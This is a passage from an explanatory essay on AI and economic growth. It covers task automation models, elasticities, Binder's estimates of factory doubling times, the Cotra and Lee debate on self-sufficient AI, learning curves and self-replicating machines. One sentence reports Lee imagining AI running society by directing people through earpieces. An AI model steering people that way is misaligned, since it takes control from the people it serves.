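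This is one reason automation can raise the pay of people who do the remaining tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of radiologists. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, but there are more radiologists now than there were then, and they earn more. Software can read scans, but radiologists also do other work.

Firms in Kremer's model can copy the whole production process as often as they like if they can find the workers. The model therefore explains how one poorly done task spoils a product, but is less useful for estimating how much an economy can make with a limited number of people.

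### A slow acceleration

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the weak-link idea to quantities. In its model, either machines or people can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. The tasks are complements, so more of one only partly makes up for a lack of another. Machines improve faster than people, so growth comes mostly from giving machines more of the tasks.

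The model also includes research. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Growth speeds up as a result, but very slowly. In the January 2026 version, output was only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher by 2060. The March version lowers the 2060 figure to 13%, or about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. Slides that Jones showed in May put the 2060 figure at about 15%.

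Computers show why the gains are so small. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computer equipment fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that its share fell even though people used far more of it. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%, roughly software's present share of the economy.

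They also consider AI that does all mental work, which they take to be a third of the economy, for free and in unlimited amounts. With their newer assumptions, output would rise by less than a fifth. Davidson and Hadshar estimated that AI directing human workers would increase physical output tenfold. The results differ mainly because Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to make the remaining manual workers and their firms far more productive, while the first calculation leaves the other two-thirds of the economy unchanged.

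### Asking ChatGPT about 1957

The projection depends on how quickly machines have taken over tasks in the past, and no official statistics measure this. Jones and Tonetti therefore asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry they studied, all of which people could do in principle. They also asked it what share of each task machines did in years such as 1957, 1967 and 1977, and averaged the answers with equal weights. Across American private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. On average, firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

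The January version prominently warns that this use of ChatGPT is the key "weak link" in the results, and that the numbers could change. The March version calls the measurement "heroic" and tests what happens if the true pace was half of ChatGPT's estimate. The minimum gap between the yearly improvement of machines and that of people then falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and most of the evidence that machines improve faster disappears. The printed instructions for the car industry also ask about the "fraction of farms" that have automated a task, presumably left over from the questions about agriculture.

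A faster pace would change the projection just as much. In a second scenario, Jones and Tonetti assume that the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improve faster and firms have automated about 4% of the remaining tasks each year. Growth then passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The scenario shows how much the projection depends on a rate that nobody has measured well, though infinite income is not a realistic forecast.

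### A ceiling on output

Suppose machines do 95% of the tasks and a fixed number of people do the other 5%, measured by their share of costs. How far more machines can raise output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, every product needs the tasks in fixed proportions. At 0.5, the model becomes

output = 1 ÷ (0.95/K + 0.05/L)

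where K is the amount of machine work and L is the amount of human work, both compared with today. If K rises to 10 and L stays at 1, output is 1 ÷ (0.095 + 0.05), or 6.9 times today's. With a hundred times the machines it is 16.8. Even with unlimited machines, the second term stays at 0.05, so output cannot pass 20.

| Tasks automated | Elasticity | Output with 10 times the machines | Output with 100 times | Ceiling |
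|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 95% | 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 95% | 0.75 | 8.5 | 61 | 8,000 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is one divided by the share of tasks left to people. *AI's Most Important Number Has Never Been Measured* uses the same formula, known in computer science as Amdahl's law. The law dates from a 1967 paper on how much faster a program can run when only part of it can be sped up.

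The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in January and 0.3 in March, which lowers the ceiling in this example from 20 to 3.6. They cite studies that estimate the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7, and argue that the figure for individual tasks must be lower, because the estimates also include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines. But this evidence all comes from economies where the number of machines had perhaps doubled or tripled. Nobody has observed what firms would do with a hundred times as many machines and the same number of workers. They would have strong reasons to redesign products so that fewer tasks needed a person, as Tesla did when it removed the fibreglass mats from its battery packs.

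### Could freed workers do the rest?

The ceiling of 20 assumes that the same number of people keep doing the remaining tasks. Binder replies that workers could move to those tasks once machines had taken over their other work. If people had to do only one task in 20, all of them could work on that task, so production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

This holds even if every product needs its tasks in fixed proportions. If machines can also partly make up for scarce workers, the effect is larger. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, setting L to 20 raises the ceiling from 20 to 400.

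But Binder's twentyfold figure assumes that people do all 20 tasks at the start. By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines already do about 81% of tasks in American business. If people were spread evenly across the other 19%, and automation then left them with 5% of all tasks, each remaining task would get only 3.8 times as many workers. The twentyfold figure is right if "one task in 20" means 5% of the work that people do now.

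It also assumes that all the freed workers can switch to the remaining tasks. The next table shows what happens if only some can. The table assumes fixed proportions, and its last column uses Binder's growth rate of 0.59 a year, which already allows for building delays.

| Freed workers who can switch | Growth before labour runs short | Time to reach that point |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 times | 5.1 years |
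| Half | 10.5 times | 4.0 years |
| A quarter | 5.8 times | 3.0 years |
| A tenth | 2.9 times | 1.8 years |

Even if only a quarter of the freed workers could switch to the remaining tasks, the economy could double about two and a half times before labour ran short. If those tasks needed rare skills that hardly any of the freed workers had, labour would run short almost immediately.

There is some reason to think that many people could learn the tasks left to them. Jones and Tonetti discuss Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Walking, seeing and handling objects come naturally to people but are difficult for robots. Many of the last tasks to be automated might therefore resemble placing parts in a phone, which new workers in Zhengzhou learned in a day. But repairing a grinding machine or finding a fault in a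 chip plant is hard for both people and machines.

Long training is a serious problem for an economy that grows quickly. If the number of qualified workers has to grow at rate g and training takes T years, then

trainees per qualified worker = e^(gT) − 1

At a growth rate of 0.59, one month of training requires one trainee for every 20 qualified workers, and a year requires four for every five. Three years requires nearly five trainees for each qualified worker, who would have little time for anything except teaching. American aircraft makers had a milder version of this problem in 1942.

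AI could shorten the training by guiding people through each step of a job, but it could do little about distance. A former office worker in London would have to move to Chile to help at a mine there, and the mine may need someone on site at all hours. Covering one post around the clock takes just over four people each working 40 hours a week, even if the robots need help for only a few minutes a day. Newcomers would also need housing, which ran short in wartime Charlestown. Robots could build homes faster, and high pay would persuade some people to move, though probably not as quickly as factories could double.

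Finally, Binder argues that engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks too by the time the economy had grown twentyfold. That would give them at least eight years, allowing for the slow first doubling. The argument is reasonable for tasks that need only more training data or a better gripper, but weaker for tasks that remain because they are especially hard.

### Cotra and Lee on machines without people

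Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debate a stricter test in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Cotra asks when AI will be self-sufficient, meaning that if every human died, AI systems could still run and repair their power stations, mines, factories and chip plants, and build more of them.

Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. An earlier post, *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), called five to ten years plausible. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

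Part of the disagreement is about what limits robots. Cotra thinks the main limit is their control software, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks the hardware is also far from good enough, especially the hands, and that cost and repair matter as much as skill. A robot whose elbow motor fails after a week is not worth buying, while a human body can work for decades and heals small injuries. Lee expects that even after someone builds a good prototype, producing 100 million to a billion cheap, reliable robots would take another 10 to 20 years.

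Lee's view comes partly from reporting on simpler machines. Six years before the debate, Lee visited a university where small robots made by Starship delivered lunches. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but most places still don't have its robots. Lee suspects that repairs, human support and thin profit margins slowed the rollout. This is fair evidence that a working robot can take years to spread, though a robot that could do most factory jobs would earn far more than one that delivers lunch.

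Repair could also hold production back, because the amount of repair work grows with the number of machines. If one technician could look after 50 robots, 500 million robots would need 10 million technicians. An economy could find that many people, but it would have to train them while the number of robots was growing.

Lee also worries about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that nobody has written down. If everyone in the chip industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Cotra answers that companies have a strong profit motive to train AI on that knowledge while the experts are still there, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. But trial and error in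 a chip plant is slow, because a single production run can take months.

The two also disagree about how many people the last stage would need. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand could support millions of robots. Lee expects tens of millions, because mining, logging and cable repair are spread across the world and each site would need someone for the 1% of work a robot cannot do. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs with specialised machines and hire people for the rest, an arrangement that would be cheaper than using humanoids.

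Needing tens of millions of people, as Lee describes, would hold back growth less than it sounds, because China already has 105 million manufacturing workers. An economy could depend on people for decades, and so fail Cotra's test, while still making many times more goods than today. The need for people would limit production only once output had grown so much that even 1% of the work required more people than were available.

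Cotra and Lee would both change their minds if robots developed differently than they expect. Cotra would watch how fast robot hands improve and how many humanoid robots factories make, while Lee gives particular weight to cost and repairability. So far, humanoid output has grown as quickly as Cotra would hope, but Tesla's robot hands are still fragile.

### Rules, owners and buyers

People could also hold back production by choice. Governments might require permits, ban some robots or limit their use. Binder expects such rules to slow growth but not stop it, because a country that allowed robots would soon be much richer and better armed than one that didn't. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much.

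Delays alone would not prevent fast growth. In the formula for construction lags, adding a year-long permit wait to every project lowers the growth rate from 0.59 to 0.42 a year, which raises the doubling time from 14 months to 20.

Binder's argument about competition is less convincing for countries that depend on imports. A few governments could slow everyone else by restricting exports of chip-making machines or magnets, at least until other countries built replacements. They might do so to protect their own lead, even if they didn't want to slow growth overall.

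Owners decide how much output to reinvest. Binder expects companies and countries to reinvest most of it to keep up with their rivals. A company with no close competitor would face less pressure of this kind, and governments could tax its profits to pay for pensions or hospitals. Such a tax would slow the building of factories, though it would also give more people money to buy what the factories made.

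Weak links also affect demand, because the people who did the remaining tasks would still have wages to spend. Jones expects scarcity to make those tasks well paid. But people tend to work less as they get richer. If the people doing the last 5% of tasks halved their hours, the ceiling in the worked example would fall from 20 to 10. They could also refuse the work. Lee thinks AI could one day run a whole society by giving people instructions through earpieces, but hopes people would refuse to accept this.

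Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), an account of Jones's argument by the managing editor of the journal that published it, also counts slow organisational and political change among the weak links. Binder replies that a few years of slow adoption make little difference to the forecast, because nobody knows whether AI capable of all mental work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is true of when rapid growth begins, but the delay would matter a great deal to a factory owner planning for the next five years.

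### Timing and reinvestment

Jones and Tonetti agree with Binder that full automation would lead to extremely fast growth. One of Jones's slides reads "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" The two sides differ mainly on how soon the last tasks will be automated. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critique of Jones and Tonetti's paper, Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general work around 2030, and interprets the paper's slower scenario as putting this in the 2040s or later. Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of the disagreement about growth to this difference in timing.

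The speed of automation has a large effect on growth even if some tasks are never automated. Suppose automation eventually raises output sevenfold, as in the worked example with ten times the machines. If that takes 60 years, output grows 3.3% a year, which few people would call an explosion, compared with 21% a year if it takes ten.

*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* tests whether the tasks left to people would hold production back, using a model in which AI quickly automates a fixed share of tasks and then no more.

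| Highest share of tasks automated | Peak growth of world output a year | Years with growth of at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% | 2037 to 2084 |
| 80% | 44% | 2038 to 2052 |
| 60% | 23% | 2038 to 2048 |
| 20% | 6% | none |

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* also finds that rapid automation, in under ten years, could cause a short surge in growth while people are still needed for some tasks. Both results assume the fast automation that Jones and Tonetti's main scenario rules out, so they cannot show which pace is right.

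The forecasts also cover different things. Jones and Tonetti project income per person for the whole economy, including services. They suggest that people may keep some tasks for decades, such as helping a dementia patient through the night, teaching kindergarten, negotiating a delicate business deal, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. A robot factory could grow without most of these tasks, though it would need electricians. Binder counts only physical output and argues that automating doctors, lawyers or babysitters is irrelevant to how fast industry can expand. Production of steel and machines could therefore double several times while national income rose much less.

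Even with the same date for machines taking over the last task, the two models would give very different growth afterwards, because they differ on what happens to the extra output. Jones and Tonetti assume that people always invest 20% of output, as they do now, and that 5% of capital wears out each year. With their starting figure of 2.5 units of capital for each unit of yearly output, capital grows by 0.20 ÷ 2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If people invested half of output, capital would grow by 15% a year, and if they invested all of it, by 35%. Once robots could staff new factories, the return on building them would be much higher, so investment seems unlikely to stay at 20%.

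## Could growth become faster than a doubling every year?

A fully automated economy could probably double in less than a year, because the yearly figure assumes that robots would keep using methods designed for people. Binder calls that assumption conservative, and later estimated that current and past production methods would allow a doubling every four to eight months. New technology could make growth faster still, but the case for an entire economy doubling every week is weak.

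### Factories without people in them

A mining company buys many things only because it employs people, such as office space, lunches, payroll software and trucks with driver's cabs. These take up steel, building work and other inputs that could go into new mines. Binder removed such purchases from the American input-output tables. Offices disappear completely, while factory buildings and vehicles become about 10% cheaper because they no longer need toilets, car parks or dashboards. Legal and accounting services shrink because a company run by AI would still need audits but not employment lawyers, though Binder calls the size of this reduction a crude estimate.

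These cuts raise the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year and shorten the doubling time from 12 months to 9. Binder trusts this step the most, because an automated site clearly doesn't need an office block. Both growth rates assume that plants run at emergency hours and that robot crews build everything as fast as the quickest projects so far.

Bringing average plants closer to the best ones adds less. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of this gap comes from things AI could supply, such as good management and research. Binder also assumes half of the possible gain would save only labour, which robots would already have made cheap. That leaves a saving of about 6% in machines and materials.

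### Cheaper machines that wear out sooner

A fast-growing economy has less reason to build machines that last. The yearly cost of owning a machine is roughly

price × (return the money could earn elsewhere + share of value lost each year)

Suppose a factory can choose between a durable machine and a cheaper one that does the same work.

| | Durable machine | Cheap machine |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $100,000 | $70,000 |
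| Value lost each year | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly cost if money earns 5% | $15,000 | $17,500 |
| Yearly cost if money earns 60% | $70,000 | $56,000 |

The durable machine is the better choice today, but the cheap one would be better in an economy that grows by 60% a year, because the $30,000 it saves could immediately buy more machines. If every machine in the two-industry example became cheaper and less durable in this way, growth would rise from 0.61 to 0.82 a year.

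It is hard to know how far engineers could take this. A foundation has to carry its load and a power line has to carry its current, however soon the owner plans to replace them. Binder asked Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to estimate a limit for each kind of equipment and building, and no measurements support its estimates. With those limits, cheaper capital goods alone would raise growth from 0.68 to just under 0.85 a year. About half of the gain would come from buildings and other structures.

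Industries could also use more labour and fewer machines once robots had made labour cheap. A plant that bought an expensive machine to avoid hiring ten workers might do better with a simple machine and more robots. In Binder's model, half of all industries would cut their other equipment per unit of output by more than half, and half would more than double their use of robots and computing.

Binder warns against taking these last figures too seriously. They come from studies of how factories responded to small changes in wages, and the model applies them to a fall of more than 90%. This extrapolation and the shorter-lived machines are the least certain parts of the estimate.

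### Why older methods allow faster growth

Industry used to manage with less equipment, which is more direct evidence that it can. For 70 years American manufacturers have replaced workers with more and better machines. This raised output per worker, but it also raised the capital needed for each unit of output. At American wages, a steel mill with fifty workers and simple equipment loses money competing with a modern mill that has five workers. If labour is nearly free, the simpler mill is the better investment, because its owner can build a second one sooner.

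An economy could not return entirely to the methods of 1947, when nobody made robots or modern chips, so Binder lets a model combine methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Robots and computing always come from 2017. For 97 of the 398 industries, the products are similar enough across the five years for the model to choose the cheapest method from any of them. Each choice brings everything else from that year with it, so a 1972 aluminium smelter uses the construction methods and law firms of 1972.

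The model takes its data for many basic materials from the oldest tables and for most machinery from 1987. The next table shows the results with building delays included.

| Methods | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 2017 methods without offices and other human needs | 0.88 | 9 months |
| The same, with better management, shorter-lived machines and more labour | 1.28 to 1.41 | about 6 months |
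| Older methods for the most comparable goods, without human needs | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Older methods for all 97 industries, with better management and shorter-lived machines | 1.69 to 1.84 | about 5 months |

The fourth row is more reliable than the rows with higher growth rates because it compares goods such as metals and electricity in physical units and adds only the step that Binder trusts most. The last row also compares machinery from different decades by its inflation-adjusted price, which is a poor guide to what the machinery could do.

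The 1947 figures may also understate how much capital industry needed. Many American machine tools were already old before the war, so the accounts probably valued them low for what they could still produce. The data on what equipment each industry owned in 1947 are also partly reconstructed from 1963 data. Still, the model takes much of its production from 1963 and 1987, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual year.

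Poorer countries might show the same pattern today. In a comment on *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, Binder expected Chinese methods, which use more labour, to allow somewhat faster growth, but had not found reliable data to test this.

All the rates in the table assume that the economy reinvests everything and keeps burning fossil fuels, and they leave out the cost of mining poorer ores. The energy source matters most, because switching to today's solar panels could cut growth by more than half. An economy that stopped using fossil fuels would therefore need better energy technology to double in well under a year.

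### A power grid built to last a year

*The AI industrial explosion, part 4* examines how quickly solar power could expand if engineers designed it for fast copying. An energy system cannot grow faster than it can produce the energy to build more of itself. Today's panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, partly because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years.

Binder's design has to last only one year. It is a thin plastic film, like the sheets that farmers spread over fields, which robots would roll out and staple to the ground. A square metre weighs 100 grams and takes about 4.1 million joules to make. It would deliver an average of 40 watts, counting nights, so

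payback time = 4,100,000 joules ÷ 40 watts = about 28 hours

Adding wires, converters, batteries for the night and a 1,000 km power line to the film raises the payback time to about 10 days. Once the energy needed to build the factories that make all this is included, the grid could double every 13 days at best, or every 16 days with building delays. If the factories needed as much capital as today's do, doubling would take about 32 days, not counting delays.

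The film depends on perovskite tandem solar cells, which nobody yet makes on a large scale. The batteries need a catalyst that has lasted hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year. Expanding the grid to 100 terawatts, more than five times the world's present energy use, would also use up known reserves of iodine and caesium. Producers could extract iodine from seawater, and other cell designs might avoid caesium.

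Even if the whole design worked, steel and machine tools would still limit growth, as they do in Binder's model when energy is free. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably speed up too, but is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains.

### What happens if robots keep getting cheaper?

Davidson and Hadshar argue in Forethought's research note that growth would speed up because producers learn as they build. If robots and other machines cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. They expect costs to halve after the number of robots has doubled between one and five times.

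Suppose the number of robots initially doubles every year, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on.

| Doublings | Time for each doubling | Time for all three | Years since the start | Robots, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 12 months | 3 years | 3 | 8 times |
| 4 to 6 | 6 months | 1.5 years | 4.5 | 64 times |
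| 7 to 9 | 3 months | 0.75 years | 5.25 | 512 times |
| 10 to 12 | 6.5 weeks | 0.38 years | 5.6 | 4,096 times |
| 13 to 15 | 3.3 weeks | 0.19 years | 5.8 | 33,000 times |

The doubling times add up to 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years, so the formula gives an infinite number of robots after six years. This is impossible, so some physical limit has to slow growth before then.

Doubling every week is 52 times as fast as doubling every year, so costs would have to halve 5.7 times. If each halving takes three doublings of the robot stock, that requires about 17 doublings, or a stock 140,000 times larger. The stock would have to be only 52 times larger if costs halved with every doubling, but 380 million times larger if each halving took five doublings.

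A single product that starts small might double 17 times, which would turn 50,000 humanoid robots into about 7 billion. But the economy as a whole already uses about 18 terawatts of power. If that also grew about 140,000 times, the economy would need about 12 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Better technology could lower the energy needed for each product, but physics sets a minimum, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that. Covering all the world's land with Binder's solar film would supply about 6,000 terawatts, enough for between eight and nine doublings at present energy use per unit of output. If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the economy would by then be doubling every seven or eight weeks.

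Davidson and Hadshar get much shorter doubling times because they count only the energy that robots need to run. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids at 100 watts each, about a billion times as many as had been built when they wrote. In their middle case, an increase of that size would bring the doubling time down to a few hours. They accept that factories, machines or infrastructure could hold growth back if their costs fell more slowly.

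This is a serious gap in the argument, because robots are a small part of what an automated economy has to build. Making robots and computing free would raise growth in Binder's model by less than a tenth. Doubling the growth rate would require buildings, furnaces and power stations to become much cheaper too.

### How far can a learning curve go?

Davidson and Hadshar had no trustworthy data on how quickly robot costs fall, so they used data from other industries. Costs halved after 1 to 2.5 doublings of production for various kinds of hardware, after 2 to 10 for energy technologies and after 1 to 10 for chemicals. The only figure for robots, a halving after one doubling, comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not publish its raw data.

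The figure of three doublings for the economy as a whole comes from Bloom and colleagues (2020), who studied how much research it takes to raise productivity, so it describes research effort more than factory experience. It is consistent with the common assumption that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production, which halves them after 3.1 doublings.

Extending such a curve by 17 doublings is much riskier than using it for the next few. If costs fell 20% per doubling, the parts for a humanoid would go from $20,000 to $450. For an 80 kg robot, that is less than $6 a kilogram, including the motors, gearboxes and chips. Metals and electricity would also have to become much cheaper, and some of them have little room to improve.

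Faster doubling may also weaken learning. In wartime production, about half of the fall in costs came with time rather than experience. If doublings take months instead of years, less of that improvement arrives between doublings, and a halving that used to take three doublings could take closer to six. AI researchers might make up for this by finding improvements faster. Binder expects AI minds to vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings, and their inventions to change production completely. That is a good reason to expect faster progress, but it gives little basis for estimating how many weeks a steelworks would take to copy itself.

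Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* questions whether growth would speed up at all. Models of explosive growth usually assume that twice as much capital produces at least twice as much output. If returns are even slightly lower, growth eventually slows. Suppose output rises with capital to the power of 0.9, so doubling capital raises output by 87%. The growth rate then falls by about 7% each time capital doubles.

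The objection is right about the long run, but the economy could expand enormously first. If each doubling of the economy cuts the growth rate by 7%, the rate halves after ten doublings, when the economy is about a thousand times larger. Learning could also outweigh this loss. If costs halve every three doublings, learning alone raises the growth rate by 26% per doubling, and growth keeps accelerating unless the power falls below about 0.67. Only strong diminishing returns would prevent acceleration early on, though they could become strong as good ores and land ran out.

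Delays are a more immediate obstacle to weekly doublings. Concrete takes about a month to harden fully. If new machines waited that long on average before they started work, then by the earlier formula for construction lags, each working machine would have to produce its own value about every 12 hours to sustain weekly doublings.

### What can fruit flies and rats tell us?

Living things show that complicated objects can copy themselves quickly. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, according to Davidson and Hadshar at Forethought. They chose animals with brains because simple bacteria, which can double in hours, might not be able to build a modern economy. Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as a limit on how fast robot populations could eventually double.

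But these animals eat food made by other organisms, which have already done most of the difficult chemistry. A fruit fly in a bowl of ripe bananas is like Von Neumann's machine in its sea of parts. Plants are a fairer comparison because they build themselves from light, air, water and a few minerals. Duckweed, a small floating plant, doubles in roughly 1.3 to 4.5 days, and the fastest algae double in a couple of hours.

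Algae and duckweed avoid much of what slows industry down, because they don't smelt metal or make chips and each cell gets its energy where it needs it. Binder points out in the fourth post that algae cannot generate electricity, form large stable structures or send energy over long distances. Algae and duckweed show that fast copying is physically possible, but they are poor evidence of how fast a system that also has to make trucks and power lines could grow.

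Biology doesn't set a firm speed limit either. Evolution favoured organisms that survived hunger, disease and predators, and a machine in a protected factory would face none of these. Davidson and Hadshar imagine machines that first multiply as simple units and then, on a signal, start building more complex equipment. Nobody has built such machines, so the length of the second stage is unknown.

### Would smaller machines copy themselves faster?

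Flies may multiply faster than rats partly because they are smaller, and smaller machines could multiply faster for the same reason. Freitas and Merkle describe the usual argument, which is that the tip of a small robot arm can move about as fast as the tip of a large one but has less far to go. If everything is a fifth as long, each movement takes a fifth of the time.

The small machine also weighs only 1/125 as much (5 × 5 × 5 = 125), and so does whatever it makes. One small machine therefore makes less material per day than a large one. But 125 of them weigh the same as the large machine and finish their products five times as fast, so together they make five times as much material per day. If the small machines are copying themselves, their doubling time also falls to one fifth.

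*It's time for a self-reproducing machine* applies this to a robotic machine shop that would make custom parts when not copying itself. An ordinary machine shop with human workers would take about a year to produce its own value in equipment. Running day and night and using shorter-lived equipment would reduce this time, but making everything a fifth of the normal size would reduce it most. Together, these changes would bring the doubling time down to about five weeks. An economy of these small machines could grow at that speed and then build full-sized ones.

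The calculation lists ovens, the spread of heat and electric motors as processes that don't speed up in this way. A small furnace loses heat faster because it has more surface for its volume. Smaller machines also need more precise parts. Gear teeth in a normal robot joint have to fit to within a few micrometres, so a gear a fifth of the size would need errors below one micrometre to work equally well. Chips would gain little, since their features are already close to the smallest that factories can print.

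The small economy would also have to buy or make its steel, and steelmaking equipment works best when it is large. A machine shop that buys metal, chips and electricity can double every five weeks only while its suppliers can meet its growing demand. The estimate is therefore more convincing for a single product early in its growth than for an economy that must also duplicate its mines and power stations.

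Nanotechnology, which would build things from parts close to the size of molecules, takes the same idea to its limit. Binder argues that even nanotechnological machines would need energy, and that storing it overnight and moving it across a country would keep the doubling time at weeks. If the machines worked only in daylight and used energy where it was collected, the main limit would be the energy needed to make the solar film. Binder cannot rule out doubling times of several days in that case, at least for energy production.
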